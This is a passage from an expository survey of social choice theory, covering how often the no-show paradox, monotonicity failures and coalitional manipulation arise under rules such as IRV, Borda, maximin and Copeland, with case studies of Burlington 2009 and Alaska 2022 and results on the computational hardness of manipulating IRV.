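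This argument requires at most 25 voters, the number in Moulin's theorem. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered that number to 12 using software that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The software also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation for up to 11 voters, so 12 is the exact threshold for four candidates. That rule has no known simple description and exists only as a lookup table.

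### How often a single voter should stay at home

Moulin's theorem guarantees at least one bad profile for each rule. *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* (Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel, 2019) measures how common such profiles are for six Condorcet-consistent rules, counting only cases where a single voter gains by abstaining.

Some of their results are exact. With three candidates, an election comes down to six whole numbers, one for each ranking, and they treated every such tally as equally likely. The tallies with a paradox are those that satisfy certain linear equations and inequalities, and a method due to the French mathematician Eugène Ehrhart gives polynomials that count them. For Copeland's rule and an odd number of voters *n*, the count is

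*n*⁴/192 − 5*n*²/96 + 3/64.

With 13 voters, this comes to 140 of the 8,568 possible tallies, or 1.6%, the highest rate for any number of voters. In large electorates of *n* voters, the rate is about 0.6/*n*, because a single voter can change the result only when some head-to-head contest is tied or one vote away from a tie.

For more candidates, the results come from simulations of a million profiles per setting. The table gives the highest rate at any electorate size for four of the rules. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are random points in a square, and voters prefer candidates closer to them.

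| Rule | 4 candidates, impartial culture | 4 candidates, spatial | 30 candidates, impartial culture | 30 candidates, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1.0% | 0.1% | 28.0% | 2.3% |
| Black | 3.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Baldwin | 3.9% | 0.4% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Copeland | 7.0% | 0.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |

All of these peaks occur at 50 voters or fewer. With 30 candidates, the results depend heavily on the model used. Black's rule has the lowest rate under impartial culture but the highest in the spatial model. In real data, Brandt and colleagues found the paradox under at least one of the six rules in only four of 315 PrefLib profiles, and never under maximin.

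Maximin has an advantage here because a single voter can gain by abstaining only if there is no Condorcet winner, which is rare in political elections. Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner and a voter who prefers *y* to *x* stays home. The lead of *x* over *y* grows, and the lead of *x* over any candidate the voter ranks below *x* shrinks to a tie at worst. So *x* still loses to nobody, *y* still loses to *x*, and maximin does not elect *y*.

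*Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) proves a limit on how much any rule can improve. It uses the smoothed model and assumes that the adversary can make the electorate average out to impartial culture. Suppose there are at least four candidates and *n* voters, and take any *B* up to √*n*. Under every rule, the adversary can then create a probability of at least order *B*/√*n* that the rule either misses the Condorcet winner or gives some group of at most *B* voters a reason to abstain. For single voters, Copeland's rule and maximin achieve the best possible order, 1/√*n*. IRV, plurality and Borda do much worse on this joint test, and their failure probability need not shrink at all as *n* grows. Plurality and Borda fail it only by not electing Condorcet winners, a problem that noise does not remove.

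The rate of 1/√*n* is much higher than the exact count's 0.6/*n* because the two assume different electorates. Under impartial culture, a head-to-head contest has about a 1/√*n* chance of being a near-tie. When every tally is equally likely, as the exact count assumes, margins are usually a sizeable fraction of *n*, so near-ties are rarer. Xia's bound also shows why it matters whether one counts individuals or groups. In a city of a million voters, a group of 1,000 is already large enough for the bound to stop shrinking, although the theorem does not specify the constant, which may depend heavily on the number of candidates.

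In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2013) tried to make the assumed electorate realistic by fitting a spatial model to real rankings. They simulated 16 million elections, with between 10 and about a million voters. Failures of monotonicity and participation caused by one voter became negligible as the electorate grew. Other problems persisted even with a million voters, when IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 0.3% of elections and plurality failed to do so in 4.5%.

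### What real IRV ballots show

In a large election, a paradox that needs one decisive voter will almost never occur, so researchers studying real ballots look for paradoxes caused by groups of any size. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 American IRV elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) covers 1,079 Scottish elections, nearly all of which filled several seats. An upward failure means a winner could have lost by being ranked higher, and a downward failure means a loser could have won by being ranked lower.

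| Failure | United States (182) | Scotland (1,079) |
|---|---|---|
| Upward monotonicity | 3 (1.6%) | 23 (2.1%) |
| Downward monotonicity | 2 (1.1%) | 17 (1.6%) |
| No-show paradox | 1 (0.5%) | 39 (3.6%) |

These figures are minimums, because no complete test for such failures is known when there are more than three candidates or when voters leave some of them unranked. The programs instead had to search for a set of ballots that would produce a failure. McCune and Graham-Squire also checked the Scottish counts by hand and found no more cases, and they believe they have found nearly all of them.

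In a Scottish count, a candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to other candidates as fractions. This can cause failures in ways that single-winner IRV cannot. In a Shetland ward in 2017, Campbell had 299 first places, exactly the quota, and won a seat at once. One of those 299 voters ranked Valente second and Westlake last, but their ballot caused Westlake to beat Valente to the final seat, by 271.12 votes to 268.35. Without that ballot, Campbell would have won a seat a round later, the other candidates' votes would have transferred differently, and Valente would have beaten Westlake by 270.34 to 270.22.

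### Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by IRV in 2009. With three candidates left, Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner, since voters preferred him to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

The result also violated monotonicity. Suppose 750 of Wright's voters (450 who had listed only Wright and 300 who had ranked Kiss second) had moved Kiss to first place. Wright would have dropped to 2,547 votes, seven behind Montroll, and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. The result did not violate participation, however. If enough of the voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third had stayed at home to eliminate Wright, Montroll would have lost too many of their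 transfers to beat Kiss.

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 violated both axioms. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) reconstructed the ballots for the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. The table shows the actual count and two hypothetical ones.

| | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Final round |
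|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual first places | 53,810 | 58,973 | 75,799 | Peltola beats Palin, 91,266 to 86,026 |
| 6,000 Palin-only voters put Peltola first | 53,810 | 52,973 | 81,799 | Begich beats Peltola, 87,859 to 85,451 |
| 6,000 Palin, Begich, Peltola voters stay at home | 53,810 | 52,973 | 75,799 | Begich beats Peltola, 81,859 to 79,451 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first. Peltola would have lost if 6,000 of Palin's supporters had switched to her. If the 6,000 voters in the last row had not voted, Begich, their second choice, would have won instead of Peltola, their last. Any number of abstainers from 5,164 to 8,407 would have had the same effect. With fewer, Palin would still have reached the final round, and with more, Begich would have had too few votes to beat Peltola.

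### Close three-way races

Both elections had three strong candidates, as an upward failure in a three-candidate IRV election requires. The candidate who originally comes last must be able to win once a different candidate goes out first. Winning takes half the votes in the new final, made up of this candidate's own first places plus transfers from the eliminated candidate, who has fewer first places. The originally last candidate must therefore start with more than a quarter of the first places, and so must the other two, who were ahead. Montroll, last in one election, had 29%, and Begich, last in the other, had 28.5%.

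Most elections don't meet this condition, so the rate depends on which ones we count. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an earlier study of IRV elections in the San Francisco Bay Area and Burlington that found a single upward failure. That is 0.7% of all 135 elections, 2.7% of the 37 that went past the first round, and 7.7% of the 13 that were competitive three-way races. These figures are imprecise because they rest on one case, but models also give higher rates for closer three-way races. Estimates for elections where all three candidates have more than a quarter of the vote start at about 10%, and one model gives 51% when the three are virtually tied.

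Something similar probably explains the most alarming recent result. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, simulated IRV elections in which candidates and voters lie on a line. With nine candidates, some group could gain by abstaining in up to 95% of profiles. These groups are usually at the ends of the line. Suppose the centrist *a*₃ wins after *a*₂, caught between *a*₁ and *a*₃, is eliminated early. If enough far-left voters stay home, *a*₁ is eliminated first, *a*₁'s remaining ballots pass to *a*₂, and *a*₂, whom the far-left voters prefer to *a*₃, can outlast *a*₃ and win.

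The 95% figure comes from models that give all nine candidates the same expected share of first-place votes, so almost every simulated election is a close race among many candidates, which is rare in politics. The rates were lower in some of Mohsin's other models. Still, the result undermines the common claim that paradoxes fade away once voters agree on a left-to-right order. Mohsin also shows that the claim does hold for Condorcet-consistent rules. With such an order, there is always a candidate who loses to nobody head-to-head, and if *a* is that candidate, removing voters who prefer *b* to *a* only puts *b* further behind. So although Moulin's theorem shows that every Condorcet-consistent rule can produce the no-show paradox in general, none does with these preferences, while IRV still can.

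### Does rarity excuse a failure?

Plassmann and Tideman think the debate about voting rules should be about how often they fail. The Borda rule doesn't guarantee victory to a majority's favourite, but in their simulations such a candidate lost at most once in 2,500 elections with 1,000 or more voters. Under the veto rule, the majority's favourite lost about once in 34 elections.

Dan Felsenthal, whom they quote, takes the opposite view: a rule that can violate monotonicity should be rejected, however rarely it does so. Few people could apply this standard to every axiom. Felsenthal also holds that a Condorcet winner should always win, and by Moulin's theorem, anyone who insists on that with four or more candidates has to accept no-show paradoxes. We therefore have to tolerate at least one kind of failure, and it seems obvious to ask how often each happens when choosing which to tolerate.

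Graham-Squire and McCune defend IRV partly by arguing that voters could hardly exploit these failures. In Alaska, thousands of Palin's supporters, but not too many, would have had to predict the order of elimination and abstain. This is a good answer to worries about strategic voting, which IRV also resists well in other ways, but a weaker answer to worries about fairness. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) replies that a paradox can happen without anyone planning it, because endorsements, debates and scandals move voters between candidates in every campaign. If Peltola had campaigned better among Palin's supporters, she could have lost without anyone voting insincerely. People might not notice, since the published result shows only the ballots as cast.

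Rare failures can also be expensive. Xia gives the example of a violation that forces a new election. If the cost is proportional to the number of voters *n* and the probability is of order 1/√*n*, the expected cost grows like √*n*. The expected cost per voter still shrinks, so this example is less worrying than it sounds. For the expected harm per voter to grow, the harm from a violation has to rise faster than the number of voters, as in Xia's other example, where every voter suffers from reading every other voter's complaint.

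The low overall rate can mislead because these failures cluster in close three-way contests, where the losers are already most likely to question the result. Burlington repealed IRV after its 2009 election. The repeal doesn't clearly show that voters care about monotonicity, because the election also failed to elect the Condorcet winner, which is easier to explain and perhaps easier to resent. But it shows that a city may abandon a rule after one bad election, even if such elections are rare. A city that often has three strong candidates should look at the failure rate for races like that, which may be several times the 1.6% in the American data.

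## How often a group of voters could gain by voting insincerely

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every voting rule is manipulable in some profile. This includes plurality, Borda and IRV, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between them.

One voter almost never decides a large election, so most comparisons of voting rules concern groups. A profile is coalitionally manipulable under a rule if some group of voters, of any size, could change their ballots and elect a candidate they all prefer to the sincere winner, while everyone else votes sincerely. If no such group exists, the rule is immune in that profile. The coalitional manipulability rate is the share of profiles that are manipulable, either in a data set or under a probability model.

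Alaska's 2022 special election, in which Begich was eliminated first and Peltola then beat Palin, was manipulable in this sense. If 2,582 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had moved Begich to the top, Palin would have been eliminated instead, by 56,391 votes to 56,392. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and those voters would have got their second choice instead of their last. Such a coalition exists whenever a majority of voters prefer another candidate to the IRV winner, because they can all rank that candidate first.

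### A model with one favoured ranking

Impartial culture is a poor tool for comparing rules by this measure, because in large electorates it gives many of them a rate of 100%. To explain why IRV does so well on real data, Durand used the perturbed culture, a model that Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. Each voter independently ranks the *m* candidates in a fixed order 1, 2, ..., *m* with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. At θ = 0 this is impartial culture, and at θ = 1 all voters agree.

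With four candidates and θ = 10%, candidate 1 is expected to get 32.5% of the first places, which is the 10% from the favoured ranking plus a quarter of the other 90%. The other candidates are expected to get 22.5% each. In a large electorate the actual shares will be very close to these, so whether a coalition could succeed depends mainly on the expected profile.

Under plurality, candidate 1 wins with a share of θ + (1 − θ)/*m*. Nobody with the favoured ranking prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1, but half of the other voters do, which is (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. If they all vote for candidate 2, they succeed when

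(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*.

Multiplying both sides by 2*m* and collecting terms gives θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2). The calculation is the same for every other rival. With four candidates, the threshold is 1/5. At θ = 10%, the 45% of voters who prefer candidate 2 outnumber candidate 1's 32.5%. At θ = 30%, only 35% prefer candidate 2, which is fewer than candidate 1's 47.5%.

In the two-round system, the two candidates with the most first-place votes go to a runoff. Electing candidate 2 is harder for a coalition here, because a majority prefers candidate 1 and would elect candidate 1 in a runoff between the two. The coalition has to keep candidate 1 out of the runoff, so both candidate 2 and a third candidate, say 3, must overtake candidate 1 in the first round.

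Voters outside the coalition prefer 1 to 2, so none of them ranks 2 first. Half of candidate 3's supporters are also outside it, and they give 3 a share of (1 − θ)/(2*m*). The coalition has to supply all the other first places that 2 and 3 need, which is possible only if

(1 − θ)/2 ≥ 2[θ + (1 − θ)/*m*] − (1 − θ)/(2*m*).

This simplifies to θ ≤ (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3), or θ ≤ 1/17 with four candidates. Durand showed that below that threshold, the coalition can divide its votes so that candidate 2 also wins the runoff.

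In an example with four candidates and θ = 5%, candidate 1 starts with 28.75% of the first-place votes and the others with 23.75% each. Half of candidate 4's supporters, or 11.875% of the electorate, prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1. If these voters split, with 6.25% of the electorate switching to candidate 2 and 5.625% to candidate 3, then candidate 2 has 30%, candidate 3 has 29.4%, and candidate 1 misses the runoff. Candidate 2 then beats candidate 3 by 50.8% to 49.2%.

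### Why IRV has a threshold of zero

Under IRV, the manipulability rate falls to zero as the electorate grows for any positive θ. Durand's proof uses a stronger version of the Condorcet winner, called a Super Condorcet Winner. This is a candidate who, in every set of *k* candidates that includes them (*k* ≥ 2), has more than 1/*k* of the first places once everyone outside the set is struck from the ballots. The condition for *k* = 2 alone is the ordinary definition of a Condorcet winner.

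Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, gives a small example with 11 voters:

- 5 voters: *b*, then *a*, then *c*
- 4 voters: *a*, then *c*, then *b*
- 2 voters: *c*, then *a*, then *b*

Candidate *a* has 4 of the 11 first places, which is more than a third, and beats *b* by 6 to 5 and *c* by 9 to 2. So *a* is a Super Condorcet Winner. Plurality elects *b*, but the two supporters of *c* can elect *a* by voting for *a* instead. IRV eliminates *c* and elects *a*, and *b*'s five supporters cannot prevent this. Since *b* loses to *a* one-on-one, they would have to get *a* eliminated in the first round. Both *b* and *c* would then need at least four votes, or eight in total, but only seven voters don't rank *a* first.

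The general argument has the same form. Let *c* be a Super Condorcet Winner.

1. *c* wins if everyone votes sincerely. When *k* candidates remain, *c* has more than 1/*k* of the votes, so someone else must have fewer, and IRV never eliminates *c*.
2. Now suppose a coalition tries to elect *d*. All its members rank *d* above *c*, so as long as *d* is still in the count, none of their sincere ballots counts for *c*. By changing those ballots, they therefore can't take any votes away from *c*.
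3. For *d* to win, *c* has to go out in some round while *d* is still in. If *k* candidates remain in that round, *c* still has more than 1/*k* of the votes, whichever candidates they are. A candidate with more than the average can't be in last place, so *c* stays in and the coalition fails.

A coalition may be able to change the order of elimination, which is why the definition has to cover every set of candidates.

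In the perturbed culture, candidate 1's expected share among any *k* candidates is θ + (1 − θ)/*k*. This is more than 1/*k* whenever θ is positive, so candidate 1 is almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner if the electorate is large enough.

But "large enough" can mean very large. In a head-to-head contest with *n* voters, candidate 1's expected share is θ/2 above one half, and chance typically moves the share by about 1/(2√*n*), so the expected lead is about θ√*n* standard deviations. At θ = 1%, the lead is only 0.3 standard deviations with 1,000 voters, but 10 with a million. Further from a rule's threshold, the limit is accurate with far fewer voters, because the rate converges exponentially fast. For plurality with four candidates and θ = 30%, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the rate is below 0.2% with 1,000 voters.

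### Super Condorcet Winners in real data

A model with a single favoured ranking is too simple for politics, so Durand also looked for Super Condorcet Winners in the Netflix and FairVote profiles.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Profiles where IRV is immune | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| Profiles where IRV is manipulable | 4.13% | 3.70% |

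Super Condorcet Winners account for 98% of IRV's immune profiles in the Netflix data and more than 99% in the FairVote data. They are surprisingly common for such a demanding definition because a candidate only has to be above average in each set, which someone with a modest lead over the whole field often is.

The FairVote rate of 3.7% is equivalent to only about six real elections. Many voters ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the rest of their rankings at random. Some of the rankings may also have been strategic already, because voters cast these ballots under IRV. Film ratings largely avoid this strategic voting problem, since there was no election to win, but preferences over films may be distributed quite differently from preferences over politicians. The two sources have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that they give such similar results for IRV.

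### When no candidate has an advantage

IRV looks much worse under impartial culture, where no ranking is favoured. In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) calculated its manipulability rate under this assumption in the limit of large electorates.

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
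| IRV manipulable | 16.9% | 34.7% | 49.9% | 62.2% | 78.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% |

They first proved that, in this model, IRV is almost always manipulable when there is no Super Condorcet Winner. Suppose the IRV winner *c* would have slightly less than 1/*k* of the votes if only some set of *k* candidates, including *c*, remained. One part of the coalition lowers the totals of the candidates outside this set so that they are eliminated first. A second part spreads its votes evenly over *c*'s remaining rivals so that each is ahead of *c*. Under impartial culture, all the totals are so close to average that a coalition only slightly larger than √*n* can do both.

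The limiting rate is therefore one minus the probability that a Super Condorcet Winner exists. With three candidates, we can work this out in the same way as the 8.8% chance of a cycle. A given candidate must beat both rivals and also get more than a third of the first places. In the limit, these are three normally distributed margins. The two head-to-head margins have a correlation of 1/3 with each other, and each has a correlation of 1/√2 with the margin over a third. The chance that all three are positive is

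1/8 + [arcsin(1/3) + 2 arcsin(1/√2)]/(4π) ≈ 0.277.

At most one of the three candidates can be a Super Condorcet Winner, so the probability that one exists is 3 × 0.277, or 83.1%, and the probability that none exists is 16.9%.

The two-round system does worse still. It is the same as IRV with three candidates, but its limiting rate is 100% with four or more. Suppose *c* wins and a coalition wants *a* to win instead. About half of all voters prefer *a* to *c*. Let a share α of them vote for *a* and the rest for another candidate *b*. Then *b* reaches the runoff ahead of *c* only if α is below (*m* − 1)/*m*, and *a* beats *b* there only if α is above 2/3. Both limits are 2/3 with three candidates, so no α works, but with four candidates any α between 2/3 and 3/4 does. At α = 0.7, for example, *a* gets 35% of the first-round votes, *b* gets 27.5% and *c* gets 25%, and *a* wins the runoff with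 51.7%.

Impartial culture seems to be close to a worst case here, as it was for cycles. Under impartial culture with 11 candidates, IRV is manipulable in 91% of profiles. In the Netflix data, the rate stays below 12% for every number of candidates from 3 to 11.

### More rules compared

In the 2026 paper, Durand calculated perturbed-culture thresholds for all the standard rules that use rankings. A lower threshold means a weaker consensus is enough to protect the rule. The table gives ten of these thresholds. Coombs' rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places, and Bucklin's rule elects the candidate with the best median rank.

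| Rule | Threshold for θ | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 20% | 28.6% |
| Black | 1/4 | 25% | 25% |
| Coombs | (*m* − 1)/(3*m* − 1) | 27.3% | 31.0% |
| Bucklin | (*m* − 2)/(2*m* − 2) | 33.3% | 44.4% |
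| Borda | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 40% | 72.7% |
| Veto | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The thresholds for Black and maximin follow from a limit on what a coalition can change. Suppose *c* is the Condorcet winner and a coalition prefers *d*. Its members already rank *d* above *c*, so they can't improve *d*'s result against *c*. They can only lower *c*'s support against some third candidate *e*. Against *e*, *c* then keeps the voters who rank *c* above both *d* and *e*, a share of at least θ + (1 − θ)/3 when *c* is candidate 1.

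If *c*'s lowest possible share against *e*, θ + (1 − θ)/3, is more than half, *c* remains the Condorcet winner whatever the coalition does, and every Condorcet-consistent rule is immune. That happens when θ > 1/4, so no Condorcet-consistent rule can have a higher threshold, and Black's rule has exactly this one. Maximin has a lower threshold of 1/7. Even if *c* loses to *e*, *d* can't win under maximin as long as *c*'s lowest head-to-head share is above *d*'s share against *c*, which is (1 − θ)/2. This holds when θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2, which simplifies to θ > 1/7.

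How often a rule is manipulable in practice depends on how much real voters agree, so a threshold doesn't predict it. The FairVote profiles are much less manipulable overall than the Netflix ones. But the model can predict which rules are more manipulable than others, and with five candidates the predicted order closely matches the observed one in both collections. According to the thresholds, the two-round system should be less manipulable than maximin with fewer than nine candidates and more manipulable with more than nine, which would be hard to guess from the rules' definitions. In the Netflix data, the two rules do switch order, though between seven and eight candidates.

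The model is less accurate for rules that depend on the lower part of the ballot. Coombs' rule is more manipulable in the data than its threshold suggests, and Bucklin's rule is less so when there are many candidates. With few candidates, the veto rule is also less manipulable than predicted, probably because the favoured ranking puts candidate 1 at the top but doesn't protect candidate 1 from last places any better than it protects the candidates in the middle. Veto is also one of the few rules whose rate stays below 100% under impartial culture, so its position depends heavily on the model.

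IRV's ranking is much more certain. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2014) compared eight single-winner rules and also found IRV the least vulnerable to strategic voting. The most vulnerable were Borda, Coombs, approval voting (where voters approve as many candidates as they like) and range voting (where they give each candidate a score). IRV therefore does best on this measure even though it violates monotonicity and participation, while Borda does badly even though it satisfies both.

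### Could such a coalition ever organise?

All these rates count a profile as manipulable even if thousands of strangers would have to act together. Those voters would need to know how everyone else would vote, agree on a candidate and trust one another to follow the plan. Under IRV, even finding the right ballots is NP-hard. For a coalition of fixed size, the chance of success falls toward zero as the electorate grows. The definition also assumes that opposing voters don't respond. In the 209-voter Borda election, two camps both voted strategically and elected the candidate whom nearly everyone liked least.

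This is a serious objection to reading the rate as a forecast of strategic voting. De Panafieu and colleagues accept it and propose interpreting the rate as a measure of regret instead. In a manipulable profile, some sincere voters will find out after the count that they could have had a result they all preferred. They can regret this even if nobody had tried to organise them.

Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, uses the French presidential election of 2002 to argue that this matters. Jacques Chirac got 19.9% in the first round, Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.9% and Lionel Jospin 16.2%, and Chirac then beat Le Pen easily. Some polls suggested that Jospin would have won a runoff against anyone. If so, the voters who preferred Jospin to Chirac were a majority and could have elected Jospin in the first round. Jospin would have reached the runoff if slightly more than 0.7% of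 voters had switched to him from minor candidates.

A heading in Durand's thesis reads "Manipulation is good. Manipulability is bad." On this view, strategic voters are only doing what any sensible participant in a game does, and the fault lies in a rule that leaves sincere voters worse off than strategic ones. Durand argues that this is a fault whether Chirac or Jospin should have won. If Chirac was the rightful winner, more skilful opponents could have taken the victory from him, and if Jospin was, sincere voting failed to elect him.

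The reply is convincing for cases like this one and Alaska, where a small and fairly obvious change would have been enough. It is less convincing for more elaborate manipulations. In the four-candidate example with θ = 5%, some of candidate 4's supporters would have to regret not voting for candidate 3 to keep candidate 1 out of the runoff so that candidate 2 could win, and few people think about their vote like that. Under plurality, the whole coalition can vote for the same candidate, and supporters of small parties often do this without any central plan. The coordination objection is weakest for plurality, so counting only the manipulations that voters could realistically carry out might well increase IRV's advantage over it.

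### What a single voter can expect to gain

Another approach estimates what each voter could expect to gain from voting insincerely before the election, when the result is still uncertain. Supporters of IRV often claim that it lets people vote sincerely. Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *How Much of an Incentive to Vote Strategically Is There in Instant Runoff Voting?*, tested this claim with 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters. For each voter, they compared the expected benefit of the best possible ballot with that of a sincere one. They varied how accurately voters could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic.

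Under plurality, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C should vote for B if A has no chance. Under IRV, ranking A first often does no harm, because the ballot passes to B when A is eliminated. But if A and B are about equally likely to reach the final round, and only B could beat C there, sincerely ranking A first may help to eliminate B and elect C.

When voters had fairly precise beliefs and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as high under plurality as under instant-runoff voting (IRV). The gap grew when beliefs were less precise and more people voted strategically. The main conclusions held when Eggers and Nowacki allowed the voting system to affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

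However, they also found that when beliefs were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, a larger share of voters could benefit from an insincere ballot under IRV than under plurality, although each gained less. These opportunities tended to disappear when beliefs were less precise or other voters were more strategic. So a well-informed voter in a sincere electorate may have more chances to manipulate IRV than its reputation suggests, but real voters are rarely that well informed.

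*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election* (2022) finds that a voter is about as likely to cast the deciding ballot under IRV as under plurality. The two rules can still differ greatly in how often an insincere ballot would serve a voter better, because a deciding ballot can be sincere.

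## One voter trying to manipulate instant-runoff voting

A chance to manipulate an election is no use to a voter who can't work out which ballot to cast. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed using this difficulty as a defence. A rule could be manipulable in principle but safe in practice if a computer would need centuries to find a useful insincere ballot. They wanted rules that are "easy to use but hard to abuse", and compared this to cryptography, where only the intended recipient should be able to decipher a message quickly.

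Bartholdi and colleagues studied a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants to find out whether any ballot of their own would elect a particular candidate. A voter who wants the best possible winner can ask this about each candidate in turn. Real voters know much less, but the researchers thought a defence against manipulation should rest on cautious assumptions.

They would have preferred to prove that manipulation is dependably hard, but using complexity theory they could only show that it is hard in the worst case. They acknowledged that real elections might be too small, or real preferences too orderly, for worst-case hardness to matter, and that someone might find a shortcut that usually works. They said that only experiments could settle these questions.

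### A method that works for Borda

Many rules offer no such protection, as Bartholdi and colleagues showed with a simple method. Suppose the manipulator knows these 21 ballots:

- 6 voters: *a*, then *b*, then *c*, then *d*
- 7 voters: *b*, then *c*, then *a*, then *d*
- 4 voters: *c*, then *a*, then *b*, then *d*
- 4 voters: *d*, then *c*, then *a*, then *b*

The manipulator is the 22nd voter, whose sincere ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. When candidates tie for last place, the rule eliminates the one latest in the alphabet.

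Under Borda, the 21 ballots give *c* 40 points, *a* and *b* 37 each, and *d* 12. If the manipulator votes sincerely, *c* beats *a* by 41 to 40. To elect *a*, the method puts *a* first and then fills the other places from the top down, each with any candidate who can take it without overtaking *a*. If no candidate fits, it reports that *a* cannot win. Such a method is called greedy because it never revises a choice.

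Here *a* has 40 points after taking first place. Candidate *b* can take second place, which brings *b* to 39 points. Candidate *c* can't take third place, because that would bring *c* to 41, but *d* can. That leaves *c* in last place with 40 points, and *a* wins on the tie-break. The voter can therefore make *a* win by submitting the ballot *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* instead of the sincere ballot, under which *a* would lose.

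The greedy method always finds a successful Borda ballot if one exists. Suppose it got stuck even though some ballot would elect *a*. Let *u* be the unplaced candidate that the successful ballot ranks highest. That ballot puts all the other unplaced candidates below *u*, so it gives *u* at least as many points as the next free place would. Even with those points *u* doesn't overtake *a*, and the greedy ballot gives *a* the maximum. So the method could have put *u* in the next free place, which means it wasn't stuck.

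The same argument covers plurality, maximin and Copeland's rule. It requires that the candidate with the highest score wins, and that ranking a candidate above more rivals on a ballot never lowers that candidate's score. With 20 candidates, the method checks at most 400 scores, although there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings.

### Why it fails for IRV

If the voter votes sincerely in the same election under IRV, *a* and *b* get seven first places each, and *c* and *d* get four each. The tie-break eliminates *d*, whose ballots transfer to *c*. This gives *c* eight votes, while *a* and *b* still have seven each. Then *b* is eliminated, and *c* beats *a* by 15 to 7.

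The manipulator can elect *a* by voting *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. Then *d* has five first places and *c* has four, so *c* is eliminated and its ballots pass to *a*. Next *d* is eliminated, and *a* beats *b* by 15 to 7. The greedy method can't find this ballot because it always puts *a* first, and then *a* reaches the final and loses regardless of how the rest of the ballot is ordered. The method would report that *a* cannot win, yet all six ballots that rank *d* first elect *a*. This is also a failure of monotonicity, since moving *a* from second place to first on the successful ballot makes *a* lose.

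The first rule that Bartholdi and colleagues proved NP-hard to manipulate was a version of Copeland's rule that chess organisations have used for tournaments. This version breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten. Swapping two rivals on a ballot can change their Copeland scores, which in turn can affect the tie-break scores of candidates who beat either of them. A manipulator can therefore accidentally help the wrong candidate.

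In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that IRV is NP-hard to manipulate too, even for one voter. Walsh quotes their claim that it was "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today" in resisting manipulation this way. Conitzer and Walsh list a few other rules that have since been proved NP-hard for one voter to manipulate, including Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score.

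Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem applies only if the number of candidates can grow without limit. For any fixed number *m*, a manipulator can try all *m*! rankings and count the votes each time, and the running time grows only modestly with the number of voters, so the problem is easy in the formal sense. Trying every ranking is also quite practical with four candidates, which allow 24 rankings. Ten candidates allow about 3.6 million, and 20 allow far too many to try. Whether IRV is safe from manipulation in elections with 20 candidates depends on whether a better method exists.

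### Searching round by round

In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang gave an algorithm for a single voter trying to manipulate instant-runoff voting (IRV). The algorithm runs the count and leaves the manipulator's ballot blank until it can make a difference. This works because an IRV ballot counts for only one candidate at a time.

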